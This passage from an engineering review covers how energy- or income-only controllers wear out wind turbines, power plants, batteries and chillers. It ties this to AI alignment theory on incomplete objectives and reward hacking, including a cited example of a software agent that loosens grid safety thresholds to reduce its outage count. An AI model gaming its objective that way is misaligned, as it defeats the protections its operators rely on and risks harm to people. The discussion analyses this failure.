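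FLORIS doesn't calculate structural loads, so the researchers penalise turbulence at nine points on each rotor and differences in wind speed across it. This penalty should rise when a wake covers part of a rotor. But it describes only the wind, so it would hardly change if a front turbine in undisturbed wind turned by 30 degrees. In the three-turbine row, the agents turned the front turbines by about 30 degrees, sometimes left and sometimes right. The penalty did little to steer them towards the direction that is easier on the blades.

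In FAST.Farm, the penalty adds up the size of the bending moments on the blades. This is closer to a structural load, but it still does not account for load cycles. A blade under a constant moment of 100 incurs a penalty of 100 and suffers no fatigue. If the moment swings evenly between 40 and 100, the average penalty falls to 70, although the blade is now wearing out.

The FLORIS and FAST.Farm penalties can also rank agents differently on how gently they treat the turbines. In the three-turbine row, the agents with the lowest penalty in FLORIS (75.5) had the highest in FAST.Farm (351.7). Another group, which produced about half as much power in FAST.Farm, had penalties of 83.9 in FLORIS and 285.7 in FAST.Farm. These figures are only weak evidence, because they don't fit the benchmark's overall scores. One group of agents scores 239.5 overall but 190.3 for power, although the load penalty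 should make the overall score lower than the power score.

Most learned controllers for wind farms optimise only for power, according to Åstrand and colleagues. Su and colleagues say that they aim for power, and that structural loads and component life belong to a broader problem. They do, however, subtract a penalty for large yaw angles, because these can shorten a turbine's life. A second penalty discourages different commands in nearly identical conditions, which should prevent some needless yaw-drive movement.

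The angle penalty is the same in both directions, although the loads may differ. It also applies only to the turbine that yaws, so it doesn't account for loads on the next turbine when the redirected wake covers half its rotor. Su and colleagues report power and yaw angles but no loads, so their test can't show how the 10% gain would affect fatigue.

### Counting fatigue inside one turbine's controller

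A controller for a single turbine can predict stress directly from a model of the turbine's tower. Before each round of planning, Loew and Bottasso's controller runs a rainflow count, which pairs each predicted peak or valley in stress with another turning point, either past or predicted. The objective then adds a penalty that rises with the distance between the predicted stress and a target. If both points are in the future, the target is halfway between them, and the penalty for the cycle is split equally between the two. If one point is already in the past, the whole penalty applies to the future point, and the target is the stress at the past point or, in many cases, the present stress.

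This penalty takes earlier swings into account, whereas the usual penalty on tower-top speed does not. Loew and Bottasso showed the effect with a simulated gust. When the controller's list of past turning points contained only stresses from a steady tower, it treated the gust as a small cycle. When they added a past stress of zero, as if the tower had recently stood unloaded, the controller identified a much larger cycle and did more to limit the peak.

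Loew and Bottasso tested the controllers on a simulated 5-megawatt turbine, with twelve ten-minute runs at each of eleven wind speeds. A simulated lidar, which uses a laser to measure the oncoming wind, supplied the forecasts. They defined profit as revenue minus the cost of tower fatigue and compared the controller that used rainflow counting with the best one that used a speed penalty.

| Wind forecast | Profit with rainflow counting, compared with the speed penalty |
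|---|---|
| Good lidar | 2.5% higher |
| Poor lidar | 5.1% higher |
| Perfect forecast | 0.4% lower |

With the good lidar, the rainflow controller also earned 30% more profit than a conventional controller that neither looks ahead nor acts to reduce fatigue. The controller with the speed penalty would therefore have earned about 27% more than the conventional one. Most of the benefit came from looking ahead and limiting tower movement in some way, and only a little came from counting the damage properly.

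Keeping the list of past stresses made the controller less sensitive to the length of its prediction horizon. Revenue and fatigue were similar for horizons of two to eight seconds, whereas without the list, profit was higher with a four-second horizon than with an eight-second one. Loew and Bottasso suggest that errors in the more distant predictions did more harm when the controller had no past stresses to rely on. A one-second horizon worked badly for all versions of the controller.

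Both types of controller reduced wear on the tower by moving the blades much more. The speed-penalty controller turned them about six times as far as the conventional one, and the rainflow controller turned them slightly further. Loew and Bottasso note that blade movement roughly doubled in other studies, and they call for more work on penalising it. Their 30% profit gain excludes wear on the pitch drives, which turn the blades, so it overstates what an owner would keep.

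The best weights on the fatigue cost were also large, from 100 to 1,000,000 depending on the version and its horizon, so a euro of tower life and a euro of electricity don't count equally in the objective.

### Giving up energy to save life

Loew and Bottasso's predictive controllers all earned less revenue than the conventional one, but those with horizons of two seconds or more had much lower fatigue costs. *Wind turbine operational optimization considering revenue and fatigue objectives*, a thesis from the University of Stuttgart, found that a turbine could reduce fatigue in all its components and remain profitable. The size of the improvement depended mostly on wind and market conditions. This makes sense, because running a turbine gently loses little revenue when electricity is cheap.

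A wind farm may be able to reduce wear without losing income when the grid operator asks it for less power than it could produce, because it can then divide the work among its turbines in many ways. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Model predictive control strategy in waked wind farms for optimal fatigue loads*, simulated a farm with 64 turbines that had to follow such orders. Their controller penalised errors in total power and changes in the wind's push on each rotor. Up to a certain weight, the penalty on changes in push had little effect on how well the farm followed its orders, but at ten times that weight the power errors became large.

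Reducing changes in load still left some turbines much more heavily loaded than others, so Zhong and colleagues added a penalty for differences from the farm's average load. This made the loads much more even across turbines but slightly increased their variation over time.

Evening out fatigue loads can reduce total damage. If one steel tower has a damage-equivalent load (DEL) 20% above the average and another has one 20% below, together they suffer 24% more damage than two towers at the average. But Zhong and colleagues evened out the thrust on the rotors at each moment, not how much it fluctuated. Two turbines under the same average thrust can wear at different rates if one stands in more turbulent air.

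### Whether measurements confirm the simulated loads

Measurements support simulated power better than they support simulated loads. Bizon Monroc and colleagues report that FAST.Farm's power predictions differ from measurements at a real farm by 2–7% on average, although the error can reach 18% for downstream turbines in light wind. Its load predictions are usually within 10% of values from a more detailed simulation, not from real turbines, and the error can reach 25% in some wind directions.

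Researchers have also compared FAST.Farm's simulated loads on turbines in a single wake with measurements at Alpha Ventus, an offshore farm in the German North Sea. Bizon Monroc and colleagues knew of no study that had tested on a real farm whether yaw angles optimised in FAST.Farm work as predicted.

A load error of 10% is as large as the smallest allowance that Åstrand and colleagues tested. If the simulation is wrong by the same percentage with and without steering, the error cancels out, because the allowance is a ratio. But FAST.Farm's error varies with wind direction, and steering changes which part of the rotor the wake hits, so the two errors may differ. If the simulation is right without steering but the true load with steering is 10% higher than predicted, a predicted rise of 10% is really a rise of 21%. A composite blade would then suffer 6.7 times the ordinary damage instead of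 2.6 times.

Field tests of controllers that limit fatigue have begun. The review *Model Predictive Control of Wind Turbines* (Khalili-Amirabadi, Jalaeian-Farimani and Ghane, 2026) mentions a recent field-validated MPC controller that helps stabilise the grid's frequency while limiting drivetrain fatigue. Loew and Bottasso consider their method ready for real turbines but have tested it only in simulation.

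A farm could check the loads from wake steering fairly quickly by fitting strain gauges to its blades and alternating between steering and ordinary control, much as the DeepMind and Trane researchers alternated controllers in their cooling plants. Comparing DELs in similar winds would show whether the loads rise as predicted. Estimating the effect on blade life would still depend on the fatigue exponent. With an exponent of 12 instead of 10, a 10% rise in load would multiply the damage by about 3.1 instead of 2.6.

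## Starts, ramps and thermal stress in power plants

Temperature changes cause the most damaging stresses in coal and gas power stations. A plant wears slowly while it runs steadily for months, but each stop and restart strains its thickest metal parts. Utilities and grid operators choose which plants to run using software whose objective often includes the fuel for a start but little or none of the wear.

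### How heating cracks thick metal

In a steam plant, steam at 500 °C or more flows through thick-walled pipes into the turbine's casing, where it drives the rotor. When hot steam reaches a cool wall, the cooler metal deeper in the wall keeps the heated surface from expanding freely, which compresses the surface and stretches the deeper metal.

Take a flat wall that heats steadily from one side and loses no heat from the other. Its hot surface settles at a temperature above the wall's average by

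ΔT = rL²/(3κ)

where r is the heating rate, L is the wall's thickness and κ is the metal's thermal diffusivity, or how quickly heat spreads through it. The stress is proportional to ΔT. If a typical boiler steel heats up by 300 °C an hour, the surface of a 10 cm wall is about 28 °C hotter than the average, which causes a stress of about 90 MPa. In a wall half as thick, both figures are a quarter as large, so the thickest parts limit how fast a plant can start.

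Power Magazine's *Cost Benefits of a Cycling Analysis on a Combined Cycle Unit* reports that thick-walled parts reach high stress only after the temperature has been changing for 15 to 30 minutes. Cracks tend to form where a groove in a rotor or a hole in a pipe concentrates the stress.

Steady running damages the metal too, through creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under constant stress. Engineers can add up the two kinds of damage by extending the Palmgren–Miner rule:

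D = Σ nᵢ/Nᵢ + Σ tⱼ/Tⱼ

The first sum is the share of fatigue life that the cycles have used. In the second, tⱼ is the time spent at a given temperature and stress, and Tⱼ is how long the part would last under those conditions. Creep and fatigue speed each other up, so the part can fail before D reaches 1, which is around where it would fail if they were independent. A hard start can permanently compress the surface, which leaves it in tension once the rest of the wall has warmed up. Over the following days, creep stretches the surface and opens tiny holes in the metal, which make it easier for fatigue cracks to grow. Some steels can reach their design limit after using only 30% of their fatigue life and 30% of their creep life.

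Old plants are vulnerable to a change in how they run. *Update of Reliability and Cost Impacts of Flexible Generation on Fossil-fueled Generators* (Kumar, 2020) gives the example of a plant that has started three to six times a year and has used 40–80% of its design life through creep. If it begins to start 50 times a year, the owner may notice nothing in the first months, but parts may fail within two to six years.

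### Hot, warm and cold starts

The longer a plant has been off, the more its metal has cooled and the more it has to warm up at the next start. Engineers therefore divide starts into hot, warm and cold, usually by how many hours the plant has been off. The limits depend on how quickly the plant cools. *Power Plant Cycling Costs* (Kumar, Besuner and colleagues, 2012) classes a start at a large coal plant as hot if the plant has been off for less than 12 hours and as cold after 40 hours. For a small coal plant, the limits are 4 and 24 hours.

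Kumar and colleagues at the engineering consultancy Intertek APTECH measure damage relative to one idealised, gentle hot start. For five coal-fired generating units, they calculated that a typical hot start did 2.1 times as much damage as this reference start, a warm start 3.0 times and a cold start 4.7 times. A drop in output of just under 30% of capacity did 0.05 times as much, so one cold start was as damaging as about 94 of these drops. The figures for starts were among the highest the consultants had seen at coal plants.

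### Why fuel-only start costs lead to extra starts

Unit commitment is the optimisation that decides which plants will be on in each hour, usually a day ahead. In a simple version, the software minimises

total cost = Σ (cᵢ pᵢₜ + sᵢ vᵢₜ)

over all plants i and hours t. Here, pᵢₜ is a plant's output, cᵢ is its cost per megawatt-hour and sᵢ is the cost of a start. The variable vᵢₜ is 1 if the plant starts in that hour and 0 otherwise. The plants must together meet demand, and each running plant must stay between its minimum and maximum output. The designer can include wear by adding it to sᵢ.

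Suppose a 600 MW coal plant generates power at $20 per MWh. A 500 MW combined-cycle gas plant, which uses the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, generates at $35 per MWh and can't run below 200 MW. Demand is 900 MW during the day, which requires both plants, and 500 MW for eight hours at night.

The gas plant can stop for the night and make a warm start in the morning. If it keeps running instead, it produces 200 MW that the coal plant could have produced for $15 per MWh less. At the lowest typical wear cost that Kumar and colleagues estimate for this type of plant, the choices compare like this:

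| Choice for the gas plant | Extra generating cost | Fuel for the start | Wear from the start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running overnight | $24,000 | $0 | $0 | $24,000 |
| Stop and restart | $0 | $4,000 | $27,500 | $31,500 |

Software that counts only fuel will stop the plant every night, because each stop appears to save $20,000. Once wear is included, each stop loses $7,500, or $1.5 million over 200 nights. But if more expensive gas raises the plant's generating cost to $45 per MWh, keeping it on overnight costs $40,000, so stopping is worth the wear.

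Lew and Brinkman (2013), in *The Western Wind and Solar Integration Study Phase 2*, tested the effect of omitting wear in a simulation of the western North American grid. They ran a scenario with a lot of wind power twice, once with wear included in the start costs and once with only fuel. The amount of electricity from each type of plant hardly changed, but the number of starts at gas plants changed greatly. These plants use little fuel to start, so wear makes up most of the cost of a start.

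A rough price for starts is much better than none. Kumar and colleagues describe an older study by J. Larson of the utility Northern States Power, which simulated five weekdays with wrong start costs. Errors of up to 50% in either direction did little harm. Setting the costs far too low did much more harm than setting them far too high, perhaps because chances to save a little by stopping a plant are more common than chances to save a lot. Kumar and colleagues believed that most utilities were using only 10–30% of the true cost.

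### Estimating the cost of a start from maintenance records

A repair bill cannot show the cost of a single start, because a cracked pipe may result from hundreds of starts and years of steady running. Intertek APTECH estimated the cost per start in a 2012 study by comparing each plant's spending with its operating history. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) and the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which oversees the reliability of the western grid, commissioned the study.

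The consultants first removed costs unrelated to how the plant ran, such as building upkeep. They then used hourly output to calculate the plant's accumulated creep and fatigue damage, and fitted a regression relating this damage to yearly spending on maintenance and replacement parts. In this method, one more start means the owner pays for some extra maintenance and also pays for the next overhaul sooner, just as an extra battery cycle brings forward the purchase of a new battery.

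As a check, the consultants interviewed staff and read the plant's work orders, judging how much of each repair was due to cycling (starts, stops and changes in output). The work orders covered 7–10 years, according to *Impacts of Renewable Generation on Fossil Fuel Unit Cycling* (Brinkman, Lew and Denholm, 2012). The consultants' company had studied over 400 generating units worldwide, of which 170 in the United States met the criteria for inclusion in the typical costs.

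The table gives the median lower-bound cost of wear per start, in 2011 dollars per megawatt of capacity. Supercritical plants run at higher steam pressures, and aeroderivative turbines are based on aircraft engines.

| Plant | Hot start | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small coal | $94 | $157 | $147 |
| Large coal | $59 | $65 | $105 |
| Supercritical coal | $54 | $64 | $104 |
| Combined-cycle gas | $35 | $55 | $79 |
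| Large gas turbine | $32 | $126 | $103 |
| Aeroderivative gas turbine | $19 | $24 | $32 |
| Gas-fired steam | $36 | $58 | $75 |

At these prices, a cold start costs a 500 MW coal plant $52,500 in wear. Aeroderivative turbines are cheap to start because their makers designed them for frequent starts.

The figures are lower bounds because of how the consultants handled uncertainty. For each plant, they found the cycling cost that best fitted its records, then lowered it and reran the regression until chance alone could no longer explain the poor fit. The table shows the medians of these low estimates, so the best estimates are higher. It also leaves out the income a plant loses when it breaks down, which the study covers separately as an increase in the rate of unplanned outages. Lew and Brinkman say the costs also exclude rare, very expensive failures, because there was too little data to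 link them to cycling.

The upper bounds are confidential, but published totals indicate the rough gap between the lower and upper bounds. *Analysis of Cycling Costs in Western Wind and Solar Integration Study* (Jordan and Venkataraman, 2012) applied both to the same simulated year of starts on a western grid without wind power. Wear from those starts cost $233 million at the lower bound and $773 million at the upper bound, 3.3 times as much.

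Even this range may understate the uncertainty, because the consultants restricted the regression's possible results in advance. For plants that mostly ran steadily, they typically required 50–75% of the wear-related spending to be unrelated to changes in output, so the regression could not show that cycling had no effect on that spending or caused most of it. Cold starts should also do more damage than warm ones, but in the table they cost less for small coal plants and large gas turbines, which suggests that the records are noisy.

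One case gives some support to the method. A client thought the estimate for a large unit was too low, because the unit would soon need about $10 million of new boiler tubes. When the consultants added this expected spending to the regression, the estimate rose by only about 15%. Costs at the unit had been rising quickly, so the original estimate already included part of the repair cost.

Spending can also be low because the owner neglects the plant. A regression on that plant's costs would then make its starts look cheap, although the neglect may cause more breakdowns later.

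### What changed by 2020

Kumar's 2020 update for WECC shows this problem across a whole fleet. It projects start costs for 2030 and adds newer types of plant, including reciprocating gas engines, which work like large car engines and have the lowest costs. For older coal and gas-fired steam plants, the projected costs of hot and warm starts are slightly lower than in the 2012 study, partly because owners are spending less on maintenance.

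Each start is projected to cause more breakdowns, even as its maintenance cost falls. In 2012, one extra hot start at a small coal plant raised that year's forced outage rate, roughly the share of time a plant is unexpectedly out of service, by 0.0086 percentage points. The projected increase for 2030 is 0.0194 percentage points, so fifty extra starts would add almost a full percentage point. A unit-commitment program that used only the maintenance cost would assign these starts a lower cost than before, even though each one would do more harm to reliability.

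Coal plants were also changing their output more than before and staying off longer when they stopped, though on average they were not starting more often. Kumar therefore expects more cold starts at large coal plants, and a higher cost for each start. Newer, highly efficient combined-cycle plants also cost somewhat more per cycle than older ones, because they were not designed to start and stop often.

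The two studies differ on the effect of faster ramping. The preliminary 2012 figures suggested that ramping 1.1 to 2 times as fast as usual would multiply the wear from a change in output by 1.5 to 10 at a large coal plant. In the 2020 update, ramping 25% faster adds no measurable cost, but doubling the rate still does at steam plants. A controller that uses the older figures might avoid moderately faster ramps that do little damage.

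### Small for the grid, large for some plants

Wind and solar power make other plants start and ramp at different times. Jordan and Venkataraman found that the extra wear would cancel only a small part of the benefit, though some utilities had feared it would cancel much of it. They simulated the western grid with up to 30% wind and solar, then added the cost of wear afterwards. At the highest share, wear costs rose by almost $150 million a year at the lower bound and over $450 million at the upper bound, while yearly fuel costs fell by about $16 billion.

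Each megawatt-hour of wind and solar saved about $85 in operating costs. The extra wear reduced this saving by 0.1–0.7% at the lower bound and 0.6–2.4% at the upper bound. The software chose the starts without accounting for the cost of wear, so Jordan and Venkataraman expected wear costs to increase less if it included them.

Lew and Brinkman then included the lower-bound start costs in the optimisation. In their scenarios, wind and solar added $35–157 million a year in cycling costs. They also assumed cheaper gas, so each megawatt-hour of wind and solar saved only about $30. When wind and solar supplied a third of US electricity on the western grid, the extra cycling offset $0.14–0.67 of that saving, or about 0.5–2%. In a scenario with less wind and solar, it offset roughly 1–3%.

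Gas prices affected cycling costs more than wind and solar did. When the researchers halved or doubled the gas price, adding wind and solar slightly reduced total cycling costs because some plants no longer needed to start at all.

These totals can hide large costs for individual plants. Brinkman and colleagues put the number of fossil-fuelled units in the study area at about 1,000, so an extra $150 million averages $150,000 per unit. But if a 500 MW combined-cycle plant went from 20 warm starts a year to 150, its wear costs would rise by about $3.6 million a year at the lower-bound price, 24 times the average. Forty-two such plants would account for the whole $150 million.

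Some of the extra wear at one plant has shifted from another. In Jordan and Venkataraman's simulations, the total number of warm starts hardly changed, but large units made more of them and small units made fewer. A grid-wide total offsets one plant's costs with another's savings, even though the plants may have different owners.

Lost revenue may be a bigger problem than wear, even for the worst-affected plants. Jordan and Venkataraman found that individual generators generally lost far more income from running less and selling at lower prices than from extra cycling. The two effects add up, however, and Lew and Brinkman leave open who should pay when a plant the grid still needs can no longer cover its costs.

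### Putting maintenance into start bids

Owners can recover some of this cost through their bids. In many US electricity markets, the owner of a gas or coal plant submits one price for starting, another for running at minimum output and a third for each additional megawatt-hour. The rules allow the start price to include maintenance costs that depend on the number of starts, often as a separate amount called a maintenance adder.

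The adder changes the unit-commitment decision. If the owner of the example gas plant bids only the $4,000 for fuel, the operator's software will stop the plant every night. Adding $27,500 for wear to the bid means the software will stop the plant only when doing so saves more than $31,500.

Grid operators review these adders, much as California's operator reviews the cycling costs of batteries. When a plant's sales don't cover the start and running costs in its accepted bid, the operator usually pays the difference. The owner of a plant that the grid can't do without could therefore profit by inflating its start price.

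Good evidence of the cost of wear is easiest to find for gas turbines, because many maintenance contracts charge by the start or require an overhaul after a set number of starts. Owners of boilers and steam turbines often have to rely on past spending, which can make the price too low when a plant begins to start more often. Kumar estimates that parts take two to six years to fail, so spending records would still reflect the low costs of steady running while the damage built up.

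### Limiting damage during a start

Bids affect how often a plant starts, and the plant's own controller affects how much damage each start does. A modestly slower start can do much less damage. In the thick-wall formula, heating the metal 20% more slowly makes the start 25% longer and reduces the stress by 20%. If damage grows with the fourth power of stress, the start does 59% less damage. Where the metal deforms permanently in each cycle, damage grows roughly with the square of the strain, so the reduction is about 36%.

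In the early 1990s, Carl Lorenzo at NASA, Asok Ray at Penn State University and their colleagues designed controllers that use this trade-off for reusable rocket engines, whose turbine blades lose much of their life during changes in thrust. The method is still called damage-mitigating control, the name used in Ray, Dai and colleagues' *Damage-Mitigating Control of a Reusable Rocket Engine*.

The usual fatigue calculation gives no result until a stress cycle is complete, which is too late for a controller that has to choose its next action. Lorenzo, Saus and colleagues (1992), in *Life Extending Control for Rocket Engines*, derived a rate of damage for each moment instead:

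dD/dt = w dDₑ/dt + (1 − w) dDₚ/dt

Dₑ is the damage from elastic strain, which disappears when the load is removed, and Dₚ is the damage from permanent deformation. The weight w is the share of the current strain swing that is elastic. Both damage terms depend on the present stress and on the last turning point, so the formula accounts for some of the loading history. The controller can then treat accumulated damage as a state of the engine, like speed or pressure, and predict and limit it.

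Lorenzo and colleagues tested the idea on a simplified simulated engine that had to raise its chamber pressure from 2,700 to 3,000 pounds per square inch. An optimiser chose how to move two oxygen valves over 50 milliseconds. It penalised errors in pressure and in the mixture of oxygen and hydrogen, but not damage. In one run, the researchers added a limit on the rate of damage at the root of a turbine blade. The pressure rose in much the same way with or without the limit.

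They also describe an earlier study of an actuator, a device that moves a load into position. There, the designers tuned the controller over a series of typical movements to minimise

J = J_P + aJ_D

where J_P measures poor performance, J_D measures damage and a sets their relative importance. The life of a critical part roughly doubled, at very little cost in the speed and accuracy of the response. *Damage-mitigating control of power systems for structural durability and high performance* is based on the same expectation of a significant gain in life for a small loss of performance.

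If the damage model leaves out how a large load changes the effect of later, smaller loads, the predicted life and the choice of controller can both be badly wrong.

Lorenzo, Ray and Holmes note that researchers later applied the approach to fossil-fuelled power plants. Large steam turbines commonly have a simpler safeguard, a thermal-stress limiter. Sensors are hard to fit inside a spinning rotor, so the limiter estimates the temperature difference within the rotor from the steam temperature or from a probe in the casing. If the estimated stress nears the limit, the limiter slows or pauses the increase in speed or output.

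Model predictive control (MPC) can plan the start that uses the least fuel or time without exceeding the stress limit in the thickest parts. Cracks may take years to appear, but the stress that causes them builds up within minutes or hours, so a fairly short prediction horizon can cover it. Pricing the damage, as well as limiting the stress, would let the controller start the plant gently on an ordinary morning and faster when electricity is scarce.

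Plants can also reduce thermal stress without new equipment. After a cycling study in 2010, the energy company Xcel retrained staff at the Riverside combined-cycle plant and changed the start procedures and control settings. Power Magazine reports that the steam temperature at one outlet rose by 900 °F (500 °C) an hour during hot starts before the changes and by 600 °F (333 °C) an hour afterwards. Across twenty other measuring points, heating rates improved by 49% on average.

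The article, written by employees of Xcel and of the consultancy that sold Xcel the study, estimates the saving at several thousand dollars per start, or nearly $100,000 over three months with ten starts a month. This figure was calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that each part's wear cost fell by the same percentage as its heating rate. If damage grows faster than stress, the real saving could be larger. The article doesn't report how much longer the new starts took or how much extra fuel they used.

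## When leaving wear out of the objective does harm

The expectation that an energy or cost objective will wear out equipment rests on four premises:

1. Some actions save energy or money but use up more of the machine's life.
2. No constraint rules those actions out.
3. The controller is able to find them.
4. The damage does not reach the controller as a cost in time to change its decisions.

If all four conditions hold, the machine will wear faster. The owner loses money only if the lost machine life is worth more than the savings.

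### Where the argument can fail

Saving energy sometimes reduces wear as well. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California whose rooftop fans ran at nearly constant speed all year. A model predictive controller that minimised energy cost cut the electricity used for heating, cooling and ventilation by about 40%. A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a fan at 80% speed needs about half the power, and its bearings make a fifth fewer turns. Running a heat pump steadily can also save energy and reduce wear, because every restart wastes some electricity and adds wear.

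A few harmful actions are enough to make an objective unsafe in principle. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls an objective hackable if it ranks even one pair of behaviours in the opposite order from the designer's true preference. An objective that counts only a battery's income meets this definition when a trade earns less than the cost of the wear it causes, because the objective still ranks that trade above staying idle. The owner's total loss depends on how often such trades come up and how much each one loses.

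Constraints stop some of these actions. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers reporting tests of such controllers on heating and cooling in real buildings. Most of the model predictive control papers set equipment limits as hard constraints. The reinforcement learning papers typically used penalties instead, because most reinforcement learning methods don't handle constraints easily. Both approaches require the designer to anticipate the limits, which proved difficult in the DeepMind and Trane chiller trials.

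Many controllers also have few ways to cause wear. In nearly three quarters of the tests that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed, the controller only adjusted settings such as room temperature, and the equipment's own controls ran the compressors and valves. But changing a temperature setting can still start a compressor.

The controller quickly detects some harm, such as the electricity that a restart wastes, but it may not detect other harm even when a machine breaks. Before the tests in spring 2025, three compressors failed in the Berkeley building, leaving one rooftop unit with no cooling and another at half capacity. The controller kept planning as if both units could cool at full capacity until the researchers lowered the limits in its model by hand.

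### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about objectives that leave something out. The paper is about AI systems whose designers can't write down everything they care about, but the mathematics applies to any optimiser.

The model describes the state of the world as a list of L attributes. The owner's true value U increases with every attribute. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The optimiser's objective counts only J of the L attributes, and the optimiser eventually gets as close as possible to the best score on that objective.

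If the process settles at one state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest value. If one were still above its lowest value, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, and score higher.

Suppose the owner of a machine values savings x and remaining life y equally, so that U = x + y. Neither can be negative, and x² + y² can't exceed 100, so each further unit of savings costs more life than the last. A controller that maximises savings alone moves down this table:

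| Savings | Remaining life | Total value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 2.80 | 9.60 | 12.40 |
| 6.00 | 8.00 | 14.00 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8.00 | 6.00 | 14.00 |
| 9.60 | 2.80 | 12.40 |
| 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |

The owner's total peaks halfway and falls below its starting value only near the end, so someone who checked early would conclude that the controller worked.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss can become as large as one likes. The states that are both possible and at least as good as any chosen level must form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. The lowest value of some omitted attribute must also be low enough. They show that the compactness condition holds if:

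- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- Every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources.
- The value gained per unit of resources never rises as an attribute increases, and eventually shrinks to zero.

### How well a chiller or a battery fits

| Condition | Chiller plant that minimises energy | Battery that maximises trading income |
|---|---|---|
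| The owner values the omitted life | Yes, unless the chillers will outlast the building | Yes, unless the site will close before the battery wears out |
| Using up more life always brings more savings or income | No, because too many starts waste electricity | Only while price differences exceed the charging losses |
| The optimiser reaches its best possible score | Often not, because rules limit the starts | Nearly, if its price forecasts are good |
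| Each further gain is worth less than the last | Usually, if it takes the largest savings first | Usually, if it takes the largest price differences first |
| The loss can grow without limit | No, it stops at the cost of repairs, replacement and downtime | No, it stops at the cost of replacement or the lost income |

A chiller controller that ignores wear stops adding starts once another start would save no electricity, so it won't destroy the chillers as fast as physically possible. A battery fits the model better, because electricity prices keep creating trades that cover the charging losses but not the wear.

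The limit on the loss matters for the theorem too. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper on the same model, Neth objects that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a floor under the omitted attribute can prevent the harm. In the example, if the machine's built-in protection keeps remaining life at 6 or above, the controller stops at a total of 14, better than the initial 12.4. The condition is too strong because it excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though optimising an incomplete objective can clearly do harm in such cases.

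Neth suggests a different condition. At least one attribute left out of the objective must currently be above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than the current state. An optimiser that settles at its best score then leaves the owner worse off than before. In the example, the condition fails with the floor at 6 but holds without the floor, because a machine with no remaining life gives a total of at most 10.

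An owner can apply this test without a formula by comparing the present controller with one that saves as much as possible but wears the machine out as fast as its limits allow. In Xu and colleagues' New England simulation, an idle battery would have done better than one that traded without pricing wear.

### Remedies in the theory

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider an optimiser that must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so any gain in its score is a real gain for the owner. For a chiller plant, a designer could allow a new controller no more starts than the old one made. Boldocký and colleagues' neural network would probably have saved less under such a limit, because much of its saving came from extra switching. But starts are only one source of wear, and the guarantee holds only if all the others stay constant too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard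 when the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown.

In their second remedy, a person regularly replaces the objective or switches the optimiser off. This doesn't help in the worst case, because the optimiser might greatly reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient optimiser, one that changes the attributes no more than its gain requires. An income-only battery controller can break this assumption when two schedules earn the same and it chooses the one that causes more wear. Even a very small charge for wear would make it choose the gentler schedule.

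A person using an efficient optimiser should choose an objective that counts the attributes with the highest value per unit of resources at that moment. Small improvements in the score then also improve the true value, as long as the person updates the objective before the state has moved too far. In the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research, contributor Flo notes that the frequency of updates matters even if every change is reversible. Wear isn't reversible, so updating a controller's objective too late does the owner even more harm.

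Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the objective covers the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of resources, and everything else stays fixed. If the owner cares only about energy and machine life, the objective covers both, which means including wear at the right price. Neth objects that the combined method requires someone to measure every attribute and its effect on the true value, and that designers use incomplete objectives because they can't do this.

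Another option is to optimise less. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues found in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that training on an imperfect reward often improved true performance up to a point and then made it worse, as in the table of savings and life. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a lower limit on the true gain when a penalty keeps the new behaviour close to an existing one. A cooling plant's old rules could serve as that existing behaviour. The limit can be uninformative if every real improvement requires something the old rules never did.

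Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, giving a very capable optimiser a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. In one of their examples, a power company gives a software agent an objective based partly on the number of outages. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and risks a much larger blackout.

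Marklund and colleagues assume in their main theorem that knowing how good one outcome is tells you nothing about any other, and in an extended version they assume the same about groups of outcomes. Equipment wear is much more predictable, since the cost of one compressor start is a good guide to the cost of the next. They also say that a designer can usually correct any single fault in an objective once someone has identified it. Wear is a known omission, so a designer can correct it by adding a price or a limit, although other omissions may remain.

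Neth proposes a less demanding approach of stopping the optimiser when things start getting worse and then improving its objective. This works only if someone notices the decline, and Neth warns that the effects may appear late and that other causes may produce or hide them.

### Why nobody sees the damage directly

An electricity meter measures energy, but no comparable instrument shows how much life a compressor has left. Engineers count its starts or record its temperatures, then use a model to estimate the damage. An error in the model affects both the controller's decisions and the owner's estimate of what those decisions cost.

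Some wear shows up in operating data; a worn compressor, for example, may draw more power for the same cooling. But the controller in the Berkeley building would have been slow to detect this. It re-estimated its models of the building and the fans every day, while the researchers had calibrated its model of the cooling coils and compressors only once, so any gradual decline would have looked like an ordinary forecasting error.

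It is hard to trace a breakdown to its cause. Zanetti and colleagues describe the alarms on the failed compressors as "of unknown origin" and do not link them to the controller. By then the building was about ten years old, and the predictive controller had run it for 77 days. If the compressors were as old as the building, and the controller wore them three times as fast as the ordinary controls, it would have added only about 4% to their total wear. The failures are therefore almost no evidence of whether the controller was hard on the compressors. Installation faults, dirt, hot weather, poor maintenance or the ordinary controls could equally have caused them.

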